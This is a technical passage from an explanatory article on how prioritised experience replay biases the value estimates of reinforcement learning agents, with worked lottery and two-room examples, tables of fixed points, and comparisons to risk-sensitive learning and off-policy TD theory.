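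When the bad outcome is more likely, the same mechanism makes an action look safer than it is. Lin's risky action brings a penalty of 10 on 80% of tries and escapes it on the rest, so its true value is −8. The estimate settles at about −7.35 at the common setting, and at −6.67 with α = 1 and no weights. There, the errors are 6.67 for an escape and −3.33 for a penalty, so the agent draws each escape twice as often as each penalty.

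Prioritised replay does not distort the learned value of an even chance of winning or losing 100. At the true value of 0, both errors have size 100, so the agent samples both outcomes equally often and their updates cancel, whatever the exponents. The same holds for any outcomes spread symmetrically around their mean, including normally distributed ones, however wide the distribution.

The bias therefore comes from asymmetry, or skew, rather than from randomness in general. With two outcomes, the estimate always moves towards the less likely one. With more than two, the direction depends on which side of the mean has the larger total after each error is raised to the power 1 + k. A few large errors on one side then outweigh many small ones on the other, even though the two sides would cancel if errors counted in proportion to their size. Noisy but symmetric rewards do not bias the value,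 but they still waste draws because their errors never disappear.

### Faster early learning from the same power

The higher power in the loss, which shifts the lottery's value, may also explain part of the method's speed. Pan and colleagues compared gradient descent on the squared and cubic losses in a simplified setting where each prediction is a separate number with its own fixed target. Each error shrinks at a rate proportional to its size under the squared loss, and to the square of its size under the cubic loss. With equal learning rates, the cubic loss therefore reduces errors larger than 1 faster and errors smaller than 1 more slowly.

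An error of 2 falls to 1 in 0.69 units of time under squared error and in 0.5 units under the cubic loss. Both losses reduce it to about 0.57 after roughly 1.25 units. Squared error is ahead from then on, reaching 0.1 after 3.0 units in total, while the cubic loss takes 9.5. Pan and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a thousand samples that all start with an error of 2, so the cubic loss is ahead until the total error has fallen from 2,000 to about 570.

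When a prediction has a single target, the choice of loss affects only the speed of learning, because the prediction can match the target exactly and bring both losses to zero. With random outcomes, the choice of loss also determines what value the agent learns.

In a regression experiment, Pan and colleagues trained a small network on noisy samples of a sine curve and tested it against the noiseless curve. The noise was normally distributed with a mean of zero, and because such noise is symmetric, the best fit under either loss is the true curve. The experiment could therefore measure how quickly the network learns with prioritised sampling, but not the bias that skewed outcomes would cause.

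### When the formula is only approximate

The equivalence assumes that every priority matches the current error. Pan and colleagues stress this condition because, in their regression experiment, updating only the priorities of the latest batch could do significantly worse than updating all of them. The same happened when they trained a DQN agent on Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill.

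Out-of-date priorities have less effect on the lottery's final value. Once the estimate has nearly stopped changing, each replay of a transition produces almost the same error as the last, so the stored priorities approach the current errors. Out-of-date priorities matter more while values are still changing, and more still when the targets depend on other estimates that keep changing. Schaul and colleagues point out that with bootstrapping, errors in the agent's estimates add noise, so targets can vary even in a deterministic environment.

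New transitions weaken the distortion slightly. They get the same initial priority whether they record a prize or a blank, so the agent's first replays of them are not biased towards either outcome. The Atari agents of Schaul and colleagues replayed each transition eight times on average, so at most one draw in eight could be a first replay, and the rest depended on recorded errors.

The formula also covers only the proportional variant. In the rank-based variant, a prize ranks above the blanks whenever its error is larger than theirs, no matter by how much. If a large buffer is filled with tries of the lottery, the prizes occupy the top 1% of ranks. With the published starting values α = 0.7 and β = 0.5, they receive about 0.01^0.65, or 5%, of the total weight, and the estimate settles at about 5.0. Ranking prevents an enormous error from dominating the draws, but in this example it produces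 a larger bias than the proportional variant, whose estimate is 3.30.

### The Huber loss reverses the comparison

All the fixed points so far are for squared error. DQN agents use the Huber loss, usually with a threshold of 1, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the estimate has a magnitude of at most 1 for any single error.

Even under uniform replay, this makes the agent underrate the lottery about a hundredfold. The prize pulls the agent's estimate, Q, upwards with strength 1 instead of nearly 100, while each blank pulls it downwards with strength Q. These pulls balance on average when 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 × Q, which gives Q ≈ 0.01, whereas the true value is 1.

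Fujimoto and colleagues treat this case in their Corollary 3. Prioritised replay raises the power of each part of the Huber loss by the residual exponent, so that errors up to 1 have a power of 2 + k and larger ones a power of 1 + k. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 these are 2.36 and 1.36. The balance for the lottery becomes

0.01 · (100 − Q)^0.36 = 0.99 · Q^1.36,

and the estimate settles at about 0.12. This is still far too low, but it is more than ten times the value under uniform replay. With α = 1 and no importance weights, the large errors have a power of exactly 2 and the estimate settles at 1, the true value. Drawing the prize more often compensates for the limit that the loss places on each of its updates.

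Here the importance weights make the estimate less accurate. As β rises to 1, the weights restore the result of uniform replay, and the lottery's estimated value falls from 0.12 to 0.01. An agent choosing between the lottery and a sure 0.5 should choose the lottery. It does so with α = 1 and no weights, but not with the common setting, and the full correction lowers its estimate further below 0.5.

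The improvement depends on the size of the prize relative to the threshold. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller prizes, still with a 1% chance of winning.

| Prize | True value | Uniform replay | α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1 |

For a prize of 1, every error lies in the quadratic part of the Huber loss, so the loss is the same as squared error and prioritising causes the familiar overestimate. For a prize of 10, prioritising gives an underestimate with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, but an overestimate with α = 1 and no weights. For a prize of 100, prioritising brings the estimate closer to the truth. Uniform replay assigns about the same value to all three lotteries, although their true values differ by up to a factor of 100.

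This is relevant to the Atari results of Schaul and colleagues, because their agents clipped TD errors in the update, which has the same effect as the Huber loss. Their agents also clipped rewards, so a random reward on the last step of an episode belongs in the first row of the table, where prioritising adds bias. A larger random difference between the values of possible next states can fall in the lower rows. If the agent also records the clipped error as the priority, a prize of 100 has a priority of only 1, and prioritising removes much less of the bias: at α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the estimate settles at 0.034 instead of 0.12.

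Fujimoto and colleagues argue that a bias towards the median may be acceptable in deep reinforcement learning, because targets are unreliable and the median is less sensitive to extreme ones. Absolute error with prioritised replay acts like a loss with a power between 1 and 2, so the learned value lies between the median and the mean. They object more strongly to powers above 2, which give outliers more influence than the mean does, and they designed corrected versions of the algorithm to avoid them. A robust loss protects the agent from misleading extreme targets, but it also discounts rare outcomes that are real, as in the lottery example.

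### Comparison with risk-sensitive learning

An agent that overvalues a lottery might seem to have learned to seek risk, and some learning algorithms are designed to produce that preference. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, which multiplies positive TD errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ gives negative errors more weight and makes the agent averse to risk, while a negative κ makes it seek risk.

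This rule depends on the sign of an error, whereas prioritised replay depends on its size. With squared error, this difference leads to different fixed points.

| Gamble | True value | Prioritised replay, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Risk-seeking rule, κ = −0.5 | Risk-averse rule, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of winning 100 | 1 | 3.30 | 2.94 | 0.34 |
| 1% chance of losing 100 | −1 | −3.30 | −0.34 | −2.94 |
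| Even chance of winning or losing 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | −50 |

Prioritised replay looks much like the risk-seeking rule on the lottery and like the risk-averse rule on the rare loss. It differs from both on the even gamble, which it values correctly even though that gamble has the widest spread of outcomes in the table. Each sign-based rule shifts all three values in one direction, but prioritised replay does not consistently raise or lower values in response to uncertainty.

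*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) studies a broader family of rules, which includes Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule and one that matches prioritised replay more closely. In this family, the agent applies a function u to the TD error δ before using it in an update, and each value settles where the average of u(δ) is zero. The closer match raises the size of the error to a power and keeps its sign. With the power set to 1 + α(1 − β) for both positive and negative errors, this rule has the same fixed points as prioritised replay with squared error.

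Shen and colleagues classify powers above 1 as risk-seeking for positive errors and risk-averse for negative errors. In one of their examples, u squares the errors and halves the positive ones, which makes the learned values overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. Prioritised replay produces the same pattern. In the earlier table, the agent values a 1% chance of 100 as if it were a 3.3% chance, and a 90% chance as if it were 83.4%. Shen and colleagues also fitted the powers to the choices of 30 people in an investment game. Most people's powers were below 1, which gives the opposite curvature.

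Shen and colleagues proved that learning rules that transform errors with a function u converge in a look-up table, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates, if the slope of u stays between two positive limits. A pure power breaks this condition because its slope is unbounded for large errors and approaches zero for small ones, so they truncate the function at large errors and approximate it near zero. Their theorem concerns an agent that transforms its errors directly. It therefore supports the fixed-point calculation but does not prove that a prioritised replay algorithm, whose buffer and priorities change, will always converge.

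Delétang and colleagues propose a rule that, when the targets are normally distributed, settles at their mean plus a chosen multiple of their variance. The designer can therefore decide how much expected return the agent should give up to avoid uncertainty, or to seek it. For the same targets, prioritised replay settles at the mean, whatever their variance. The designer can adjust prioritised replay's sensitivity to rare outcomes only indirectly, through α and β, which researchers usually tune for game scores or learning speed.

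## What is learned when the network cannot fit every state

Even when no outcome is random, prioritised replay trains the agent more on some state-action pairs than on others. Whether this changes the final values depends on whether the model can fit every pair at once.

### When extra training makes no difference

Let d(s,a) be the share of training that a pair receives, counting both how often the agent draws it and the size of its importance weights. The average update to the model's parameters is then proportional to

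Σ d(s,a) · b(s,a) · ∇Q(s,a),

where b(s,a) is the Bellman error of the pair and the gradient ∇Q(s,a) is the direction in which a change of parameters raises Q(s,a) fastest. If every Bellman error is zero, every term in the sum is zero, whatever the shares. A model that can represent the correct values therefore has a fixed point there under any division of training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) proves a similar result for methods that train a policy directly: if the gradient is zero in every state, the parameters are at a stationary point under any state weighting.

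The result needs two conditions. The agent must train on every pair, because the data cannot correct the value of a pair it never draws. It must also draw the outcomes of each pair in their true proportions, which always happens in a deterministic environment but can fail to happen in a random one, as in the lottery example.

A look-up table can fit every pair, and a large network may come close. Even then, the result shows only that the correct values are a fixed point, not that training will reach them.

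### The projected Bellman equation

When the model cannot represent the correct values, no setting of its parameters makes every Bellman error zero. If the model is linear, meaning that each value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, the estimates settle (if they settle at all) where

Q = Π_d T Q.

Here T replaces each value with its average target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The model usually cannot represent the resulting values exactly, so the projection Π_d replaces them with the closest values the model can represent. Distance is the sum of squared differences over all state-action pairs, with each pair weighted by d(s,a). At the fixed point, applying T and then Π_d leaves the agent's values unchanged.

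The shares d appear only in the projection. If the model can represent any set of values, the projection changes nothing, leaving the ordinary Bellman equation. Otherwise, the shares determine which errors the model reduces and which it leaves in place.

### Two rooms that look the same

Suppose an agent can open a chest in either of two rooms, after which the episode ends. The chest in room A is always empty, and the chest in room B always gives a reward of 10. The network cannot distinguish the rooms, so it must give both chests the same value. In the buffer, 90% of the chest openings are from room A and 10% are from room B.

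The targets are 0 and 10, and the projection is the single value c that minimises 0.9 · c² + 0.1 · (10 − c)². That value is the weighted mean of the targets, so uniform replay with squared error gives c = 1.

With prioritised replay, the estimate rises until the two rooms balance, just as the lottery's prizes and blanks did:

0.1 · (10 − Q)^(1+k) = 0.9 · Q^(1+k),

where k is again the residual exponent. The table gives the solutions for squared error.

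| Setting | Room B's share of training | Learned value | Average squared error over the buffer | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay | 10% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 9.0 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 16.6% | 1.66 | 9.43 | 8.3 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0 | 20.2% | 2.02 | 10.04 | 8.0 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 25% | 2.50 | 11.25 | 7.5 |

Prioritising reduces the largest error and increases the average squared error, as the higher power in the equivalent loss implies.

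The agent would learn the same values for a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of winning 10. A difference that the model cannot represent affects learning in the same way as chance, because in both cases one estimate has to serve several targets. Schaul and colleagues list random outcomes, hidden information and limited network capacity as reasons the TD error can be a misleading priority, since each can leave the agent with transitions whose errors it cannot remove.

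The Huber loss lowers these values, as it did for the lottery. With a threshold of 1, uniform replay gives both chests a value of 0.11. Prioritising with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 raises this to 0.36, and prioritising with α = 1 and no importance weights raises it to 1, the mean of the buffer.

The rooms differ from a lottery because the agent could learn to tell them apart, with a larger network if the screens differ slightly, or with a memory of how it arrived if the screens are identical. No improvement to the model would let it predict a random prize.

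The other difference is in the Bellman error, which is zero for a correctly valued lottery. In the rooms example, each room has only one outcome, so the Bellman errors at the uniform-replay estimate are −1 and 9. Using these exact errors as priorities would still train the agent too much on room B, so removing the noise from the priorities doesn't remove this source of bias.

### Which weighting is right

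The unbiased value of the chests is 1 only if the buffer's proportions are right, and those proportions come from the agent's old policies. Suppose the current policy has learned a better route, and a quarter of the chests it opens are now in room B. The average reward for opening a chest is then 2.5, and uniform replay underestimates it.

In this case, prioritised replay with α = 1 and no weights happens to give the right answer, but it would also give 2.5 if the current policy never entered room B. Prioritised replay tends to favour recent experience, which can move training towards the current policy's proportions, but the priority formula does not measure how often that policy visits a state.

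On-policy weighting, which weights each state by how often the policy visits it, has a theoretical advantage when the agent bootstraps. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) studied an agent that estimates the values of a fixed policy with a linear model. They proved that if the agent learns from states in the order the policy visits them, the estimates converge with probability 1 under standard conditions. They also proved that, with one-step bootstrapping, the error of the converged estimates is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the model could achieve, with both errors measured under on-policy weighting.

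For γ = 0.99, the bound allows an error of up to 100 times the minimum. A tighter version, 1/√(1 − γ²), reduces this to about 7 times. Both bounds guarantee that a model that can represent the values well will learn a reasonable approximation, though neither predicts the actual error.

The proof depends on the fact that under on-policy weighting, where the agent samples states in proportion to how often the policy visits them in the long run, the next states follow the same distribution. Averaging over next states therefore cannot increase the weighted error. Discounting then multiplies the error by γ, and the projection cannot increase it, so repeating these steps brings the estimates closer to a single fixed point.

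Under any other weighting, the agent may rarely train on a state but often use its value in targets. An error in that value can then spread to other states faster than training corrects it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any fixed sampling distribution chosen without regard to the environment's dynamics, the estimates diverge in some environment with some linear model.

Even estimates that converge can be poor. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) gives an example with two states, each followed by either state with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The model has one parameter, w, and estimates the values as w and 1.051w, so with w = 1 its largest error is only 0.001.

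The policy spends half its time in each state. If training data comes equally from both, the fixed point is w = 0.998, which is very accurate. If 70% comes from the first state, the fixed point is 1.31, and at 71% it is 3.68. At about 71.1% it goes to infinity, although the model and the environment have not changed. Above that share, a finite fixed point exists again, but ordinary updates move away from it.

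Kolter designed this example to fail, and the errors are extreme only in a narrow range of shares. He also identified a set of other weightings under which the error is bounded, though the bound loosens as the weighting moves away from the on-policy one. The example still rules out a general guarantee for training on states in arbitrary proportions.

This affects uniform replay as well, because a buffer filled by many old policies rarely contains states in the proportions that the current policy visits them. Fujimoto and colleagues note that a uniform sample of the buffer often fails to represent the data of interest, and that other weightings may be preferable. At β = 1, importance weights restore the buffer's proportions rather than the current policy's, so they don't restore the guarantee of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

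*A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares ways of weighting states on a random walk with 19 states. It calculates the fixed points directly for several sets of features, so differences in learning speed cannot affect the result. Weighting states by how often the data-collecting policy visited them gave the largest errors for every set of features, even when the error was measured with that same weighting. Training on states in the proportions used for evaluation therefore does not always give the lowest error when the agent bootstraps.

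Emphatic weighting usually did best in this comparison. It starts from how often each state appears in the data and adds weight to states that the policy being evaluated would go on to visit, because other states' values depend on theirs. *Emphatic TD Bellman Operator is a Contraction* (2015) proves that this weighting also bounds the error of the fixed point. An agent can therefore gain accuracy by sampling non-uniformly if the weighting reflects how states lead to one another. Prioritised replay instead weights by the size of the errors, which may not be large in the states that other values depend on.

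These theorems apply to a fixed policy and a linear model. A Q-learning agent changes its policy as its values change, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say their analysis doesn't cover this case. They constructed a nonlinear model, which they called somewhat contrived, that diverges even with on-policy sampling. For a deep Q-network, on-policy weighting is a better-motivated standard than uniform replay, but it doesn't guarantee good values.

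### Can prioritising help the network tell states apart?

So far, the model's features have been fixed, but a neural network learns its own. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the extra attention to badly fitted states could then become an advantage. In their account, the lower layers of a network learn a representation of the state, and the top layers compute a value from it. Errors fall quickly on transitions from states that are already well represented, so the agent replays those transitions less. Training then concentrates on poorly represented states, including different states that the network treats as the same. They hypothesise that this puts more resources into separating those states, if the observations and the network's capacity allow it.

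In the chest example, suppose the network has a parameter that raises only the value of the chest in room B. The average update to that parameter is proportional to room B's share of training multiplied by its error. This product is 0.10 × 9 = 0.90 at the uniform-replay estimate. At the estimates in the table, it is about 1.38 for α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and about 1.88 for α = 1 with no weights. With the same overall step size, prioritising would initially separate the two rooms' values roughly one and a half to two times as fast as uniform replay.

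Once the network has separated the rooms, it can learn 0 for one chest and 10 for the other, which removes both errors and the bias. On this view, prioritisation shifts the value to 1.66 or 2.5 only temporarily, and in return the network learns the distinction sooner. If the network never separates the rooms, the shift remains for as long as the agent leaves the prioritisation partly uncorrected.

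In the same calculation, importance weights with β = 1 return room B's share to 10% and the push to 0.90, removing this advantage along with the bias.

Schaul and colleagues did not test the hypothesis directly. Their closest evidence comes from classifying handwritten digits. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 but left the test set balanced. A network trained with prioritised sampling (α = 1 and β = 0) made fewer test errors than one trained with uniform sampling. It performed nearly as well as a uniformly sampled network whose errors on the rare digits counted 100 times as much in training, even though its sampling used no information about the imbalance.

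The experiment shows that prioritising can find and emphasise rare examples that a network has not yet learned. The test was preliminary, with three random initialisations, and differs from value learning in ways that favour prioritising. Each image has a fixed, almost always correct label, so a large error usually means that the network has something to learn. A value network also has large errors when its targets are wrong. The test set was also balanced, which favoured giving rare digits more weight than they had in the training data. An agent gains from the equivalent change only if the rare states matter more to its future decisions than their frequency in the buffer suggests.

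### How values can inflate early in training

Wrong targets are most common early in training, when the agent has learned few of the values it uses to compute them. Combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad", can make value estimates grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains this danger with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

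In the example, every reward is 0, and a single parameter w gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The correct values are both 0, which the model represents exactly when w = 0. Suppose the first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and γ = 0.9.

If w starts at 1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and its TD error is 0.8, so training on it raises w. This also raises the value of the second state, and therefore the first state's next target. The second state has the same target but a value of 2, so its error is −0.2. Its value changes by 2 for each unit change in w, so training on it changes w in proportion to 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4, compared with 0.8 for the first state. To keep w from growing, the agent must train on the second state at least twice as often as on the first. An on-policy agent does this easily because it keeps returning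 to the second state.

Suppose the agent repeatedly restarts in the first state, and its buffer holds five transitions from the second state for every one from the first. The average update to w is proportional to the following sums.

| Sampling | Push from the first state | Push from the second state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 5 × (−0.4) = −2.0 | −1.2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 5 × 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.40 | +0.24 |

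With uniform replay, w shrinks towards the correct value of 0. With full prioritisation and no weights, the agent draws each transition from the first state four times as often as each one from the second, and w grows. Both errors grow in proportion to w, so the ratio between the priorities stays the same and w keeps growing. w = 0 is still a fixed point, as it is under any weighting, but training moves w away from it.

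With the common setting, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, w does not grow on this buffer. It would grow only if the buffer held fewer than about 3.3 transitions from the second state for each one from the first. For uniform replay, the limit is 2. Partial correction therefore narrows the range of buffers on which w grows, but the range is still wider than with uniform replay.

Prioritising can also reduce inflated values. If the second state sometimes ended the episode, the final transition would have a target of 0 and an error of −2 at w = 1, the largest in magnitude of any transition. Drawing it more often would bring w down faster. Whether prioritising inflates the values depends on whether the largest errors come from inflated targets or from transitions that correct the inflation.

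In a neural network, value inflation can begin with a genuine reward. Suppose an agent finds a reward at the end of a long sequence of states and replays that transition many times. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, it also raises the values of similar states nearby. These higher values enter the targets of the states before them, which then have large errors and high priorities. The overestimate can spread backwards before the agent has trained enough on the other states to correct it. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes this explanation for a temporary rise in measured error with a simple form of prioritised replay.

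Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for inflated values in 57 Atari games, running 336 combinations of settings three times on each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size. They called any larger estimate soft divergence, which became more common as they raised α through 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. This fits the view that uneven sampling makes learning less stable, though some of the effect may instead come from the larger gradients of high-error transitions.

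Estimates often rose above a million, but they typically fell back below 100 and did not grow without limit in any run. In the two-state example, the values also grow at first and then return to 0 if the model has a second learnable parameter. The extra flexibility lets the network eventually undo the error, so early inflation need not bias the final values.

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning and was much rarer when a target network supplied the values in the targets. In the two-state example, however, a target network only slows the growth of the values, because each update copies the inflated values into it.

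Van Hasselt and colleagues found more soft divergence in larger networks. They had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a network that could store every value separately would behave like a look-up table. Greater capacity may reduce the compromises a network must make at the end of training, but it doesn't necessarily stop earlier updates from spreading errors between states.

A large TD error can mean that the current estimate is wrong, that the target is wrong, or both. Prioritised replay treats these cases alike, whereas DisCor, a later algorithm, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are likely to be inaccurate.

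## How distorted values change actions and later experience

If an agent overrates every action in a state by 50, it behaves as it would with correct values, because the order of the estimates stays the same. Errors change a choice only when they differ between actions by more than the true values do. At the common setting of α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the agent values the lottery with a 1% chance of 100 at 3.30, so it turns down a sure 3 but not a sure 5.

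Van Hasselt and colleagues found that unrealistic value estimates usually went with low scores on Atari games. A few Q-learning agents were exceptions. They played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, ten times the largest possible true value, which suggested that the order of their action values was still roughly right. Strong prioritisation (α of 1 or 2) also usually went with low scores.

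An error can also change the choice in an earlier state without changing the choice in the state where it occurs. Suppose an agent overrates both actions in a room by 2. It still picks the right action once inside, but the error also raises its estimate of the value of entering the room, so it may enter when going elsewhere would be better.

### A reversed choice in an experiment

*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) gave agents a choice between this lottery and a sure reward of 2. The agents trained for 50,000 steps with squared error and a discount factor of 0, so they learned from immediate rewards alone. Always taking the sure reward earns 2 per try, while always playing the lottery earns 1 on average.

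The fixed-point formula for the lottery predicts that the agent will switch to the wrong action once the residual exponent α(1 − β) exceeds about 0.18, because the lottery's estimated value then rises above 2. The table compares this prediction with the average return during training over ten runs per setting.

| α | β | Residual exponent | Predicted value of the lottery | Measured average return |
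|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 1.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 2.83 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 2.83 | 1.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 3.30 | 1.02 |

The prediction holds up well. With weak prioritisation, the estimate is too high, but the agent still ranks the actions correctly and loses almost nothing. At the common setting, it plays the lottery for nearly all of training. When two settings have the same residual exponent, the one that relies more on importance weights does worse, probably because these agents divide each weight by the largest in its batch, which weakens the correction.

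Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also measured the distortion. At the common setting, the weighted average target for the lottery was 2.4 above its average in the buffer, close to the formula's prediction of 2.3. They then tried a sampler that picks a state-action pair by priority but draws uniformly from the outcomes recorded for that pair. With this sampler, the agent earned 1.97 at the same setting. Since the sampler still trains some pairs more than others, this suggests that the mix of outcomes caused the reversal.

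Raising β from 0.4 to 1 during training corrected the final action in every run, but only after the agent had spent about half of training on the wrong one. Under the formula, the agent should switch to the right action at β ≈ 0.70, halfway through the schedule, which would give an average return of about 1.5. The measured average was 1.59.

### Splitting the lottery into two steps

Now suppose the agent must win two draws in a row, each with a 10% chance of success, to collect the reward of 100. Losing either draw ends the episode with no reward, and there is no discounting. The chance of winning both is 1%, so the total reward has the same distribution as before and the true value is still 1.

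After the first win, the agent has a 10% chance of 100. With squared error and the common setting, it values that chance at 16.58 instead of 10. This estimate becomes the target for a win in the first draw, so the agent starts with a 10% chance of 16.58. It overrates that chance by the same factor, and its estimate before the first draw settles at 0.1658 × 16.58 ≈ 2.75.

If the second estimate had been correct, the first would have settled at 1.66. Bootstrapping carries the error from the second draw back into the first estimate, and the first draw adds its own error. The result is still lower than the 3.30 of the one-step lottery, because prioritising exaggerates a one-in-ten chance much less than a one-in-a-hundred chance. An agent offered a certain reward of 3 as the alternative will play the one-step lottery but refuse the two-step one, although both give the same rewards with the same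 probabilities.

With more draws, the difference becomes larger. The next table keeps the overall chance at 1% and divides it equally among the draws.

| Number of draws | Chance of winning each | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 1 | 2.17 |
| 7 | 51.8% | 1 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 79.4% | 1 | 0.18 |

When each draw is more likely to succeed than fail, prioritising exaggerates the risk of failure because failure is the rarer outcome. In a lottery with 20 draws, the exaggeration recurs at each draw, so the agent values the lottery at less than a fifth of its true value.

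The total reward has the same distribution in every row of this table, so no fixed attitude to that distribution could produce these values. The learned value depends on when the uncertainty resolves and in how many stages. Timing also matters under rules that transform TD errors according to their sign. For example, the risk-seeking rule with κ = −0.5 gives the one-step lottery a value of 2.94 and the two-step version a value of 6.25. But that rule overweights the favourable outcome at every draw, while prioritised replay can shift the value in either direction, depending on how the environment divides up its randomness.

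Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested a reversal that depends on bootstrapping. At the start, the agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 1 after eleven steps, and a risky branch, which has a 1% chance of paying 80 after two steps. The risky branch is worth 0.8 on average, before discounting. No reward arrives until after the choice, so an error in valuing the risky branch can affect the choice only through the bootstrapped targets. At the common setting, the agents earned 0.81 on average, about what they would get by always taking the risky branch. With β = 1, they earned 0.94.

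A target network slows this backward spread but doesn't change where it ends. Panahi and colleagues tested target networks on a chain of 50 states with a reward at one end, using a simple form of prioritised replay without importance weights. They copied the learned values to the target network after every update, every 100 updates or every 500. Less frequent copying reduced the early spike in error, but it also slowed the spread of correct information about the reward, so the gain over uniform replay was minor.

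### The loop through the buffer

The analysis so far has assumed fixed data. In practice, the agent's choices determine what enters the buffer. An agent that overrates the lottery plays it more often, which fills the buffer with lottery plays and pushes out older experience of the alternatives.

New transitions also enter the replay buffer at the highest priority recorded so far, so experience from the current, distorted policy reaches training quickly. If errors are not clipped, one early prize can set that priority for the rest of training. Each later transition, even one with a perfectly predictable reward, is then treated as if its TD error were close to 100 until it is first replayed. In one run by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, the agent had returned to the safe action and every sampled TD error was zero. They estimated that one or two of that action's 4,953 transitions still had nearly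 all of its sampling probability. This did no harm because all of those transitions recorded the same reward. In a larger problem, it would tie a network's training closely to the agent's most recent actions.

The loop corrects errors due to chance, since an agent that overrates an action will try it, get less reward than it predicted and lower the estimate. Suppose the first 100 plays of the lottery include two prizes instead of one. Uniform replay then learns a value of 2, and prioritised replay at the common setting learns 5.41. As the agent keeps playing, the share of prizes approaches 1%, and the two estimates fall to 1 and 3.30, which removes the effect of the lucky start from both.

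The remaining 2.30 does not shrink with further plays. As long as α(1 − β) stays above zero, prioritised replay distorts the proportions of each new batch of outcomes in the same way.

When the agent undervalues an action, by contrast, it stops collecting data about it except when exploring. At the common setting, for example, the agent values a 90% chance of 100 at only 83.4, so it prefers a sure 86 even though the gamble is worth 90 on average.

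Many agents explore by choosing a random action on a small fraction of steps. If that fraction is 2% and there are two actions, the agent takes the rejected one on 1% of steps, so a buffer of 5,000 transitions holds about 50 tries of it. If β then reaches 1, which removes the bias, the estimate becomes the average of those 50 tries. In about one in eight such buffers, so few tries succeed that the average is still below 86. With ten actions and 1% random choices, the agent tries each rejected action only once per thousand visits to the state. If the better option is a route of several steps, the agent has to find each step by chance.

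Rare outcomes can disappear from the buffer entirely. In the run just described, the buffer held 47 tries of the lottery and no prizes. Under any form of replay, an agent that trained on that buffer for long enough would value the lottery at 0. The mistake did no harm here because the lottery was the worse option anyway, but an agent could undervalue a rare prize that was worth pursuing in the same way.

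Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also studied exaggerated losses, using a slippery 8-by-8 grid where the agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −300 for falling into a hole, and slips on 1% of moves. They calculated that with α = 0.6 and no importance weights, prioritised replay would lower the average target of one of the best available moves by about 50. With β rising towards 1, prioritised agents reached the goal in 62% of episodes near the end of training, compared with 86% under uniform replay. This is consistent with the agents having come to underrate good moves near holes. The evidence is weaker than for the lottery because, at the fixed common setting, the advantage of the corrected sampler varied so much between runs that the confidence interval included zero.

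### Overestimation from taking the maximum

Even with uniform replay, Q-learning has another source of inflated values, called maximisation bias. Q-learning's target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often one that happens to be too high. The target can therefore be too high on average even when each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

Prioritised replay can worsen the overestimation caused by taking the highest of several estimated values. Suppose an action leads to one of many equally likely next states, all with a true value of 0. Each offers ten actions, and the estimate for each action has a 1% chance of being 10 too high, a 1% chance of being 10 too low, and is otherwise exact. The highest estimate is then 10 in 9.6% of the next states and 0 in almost all the others. Under uniform replay, the agent values the first action at 0.96. Prioritised replay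 at the common setting raises this to 1.61, because the high targets are rare and produce the largest errors, so they are replayed more often.

Prioritising can also reduce overestimation. If each next state has only two actions, and every estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the highest estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise. The low targets are now the rare ones, so prioritising reduces the overestimate from 0.5 to 0.38.

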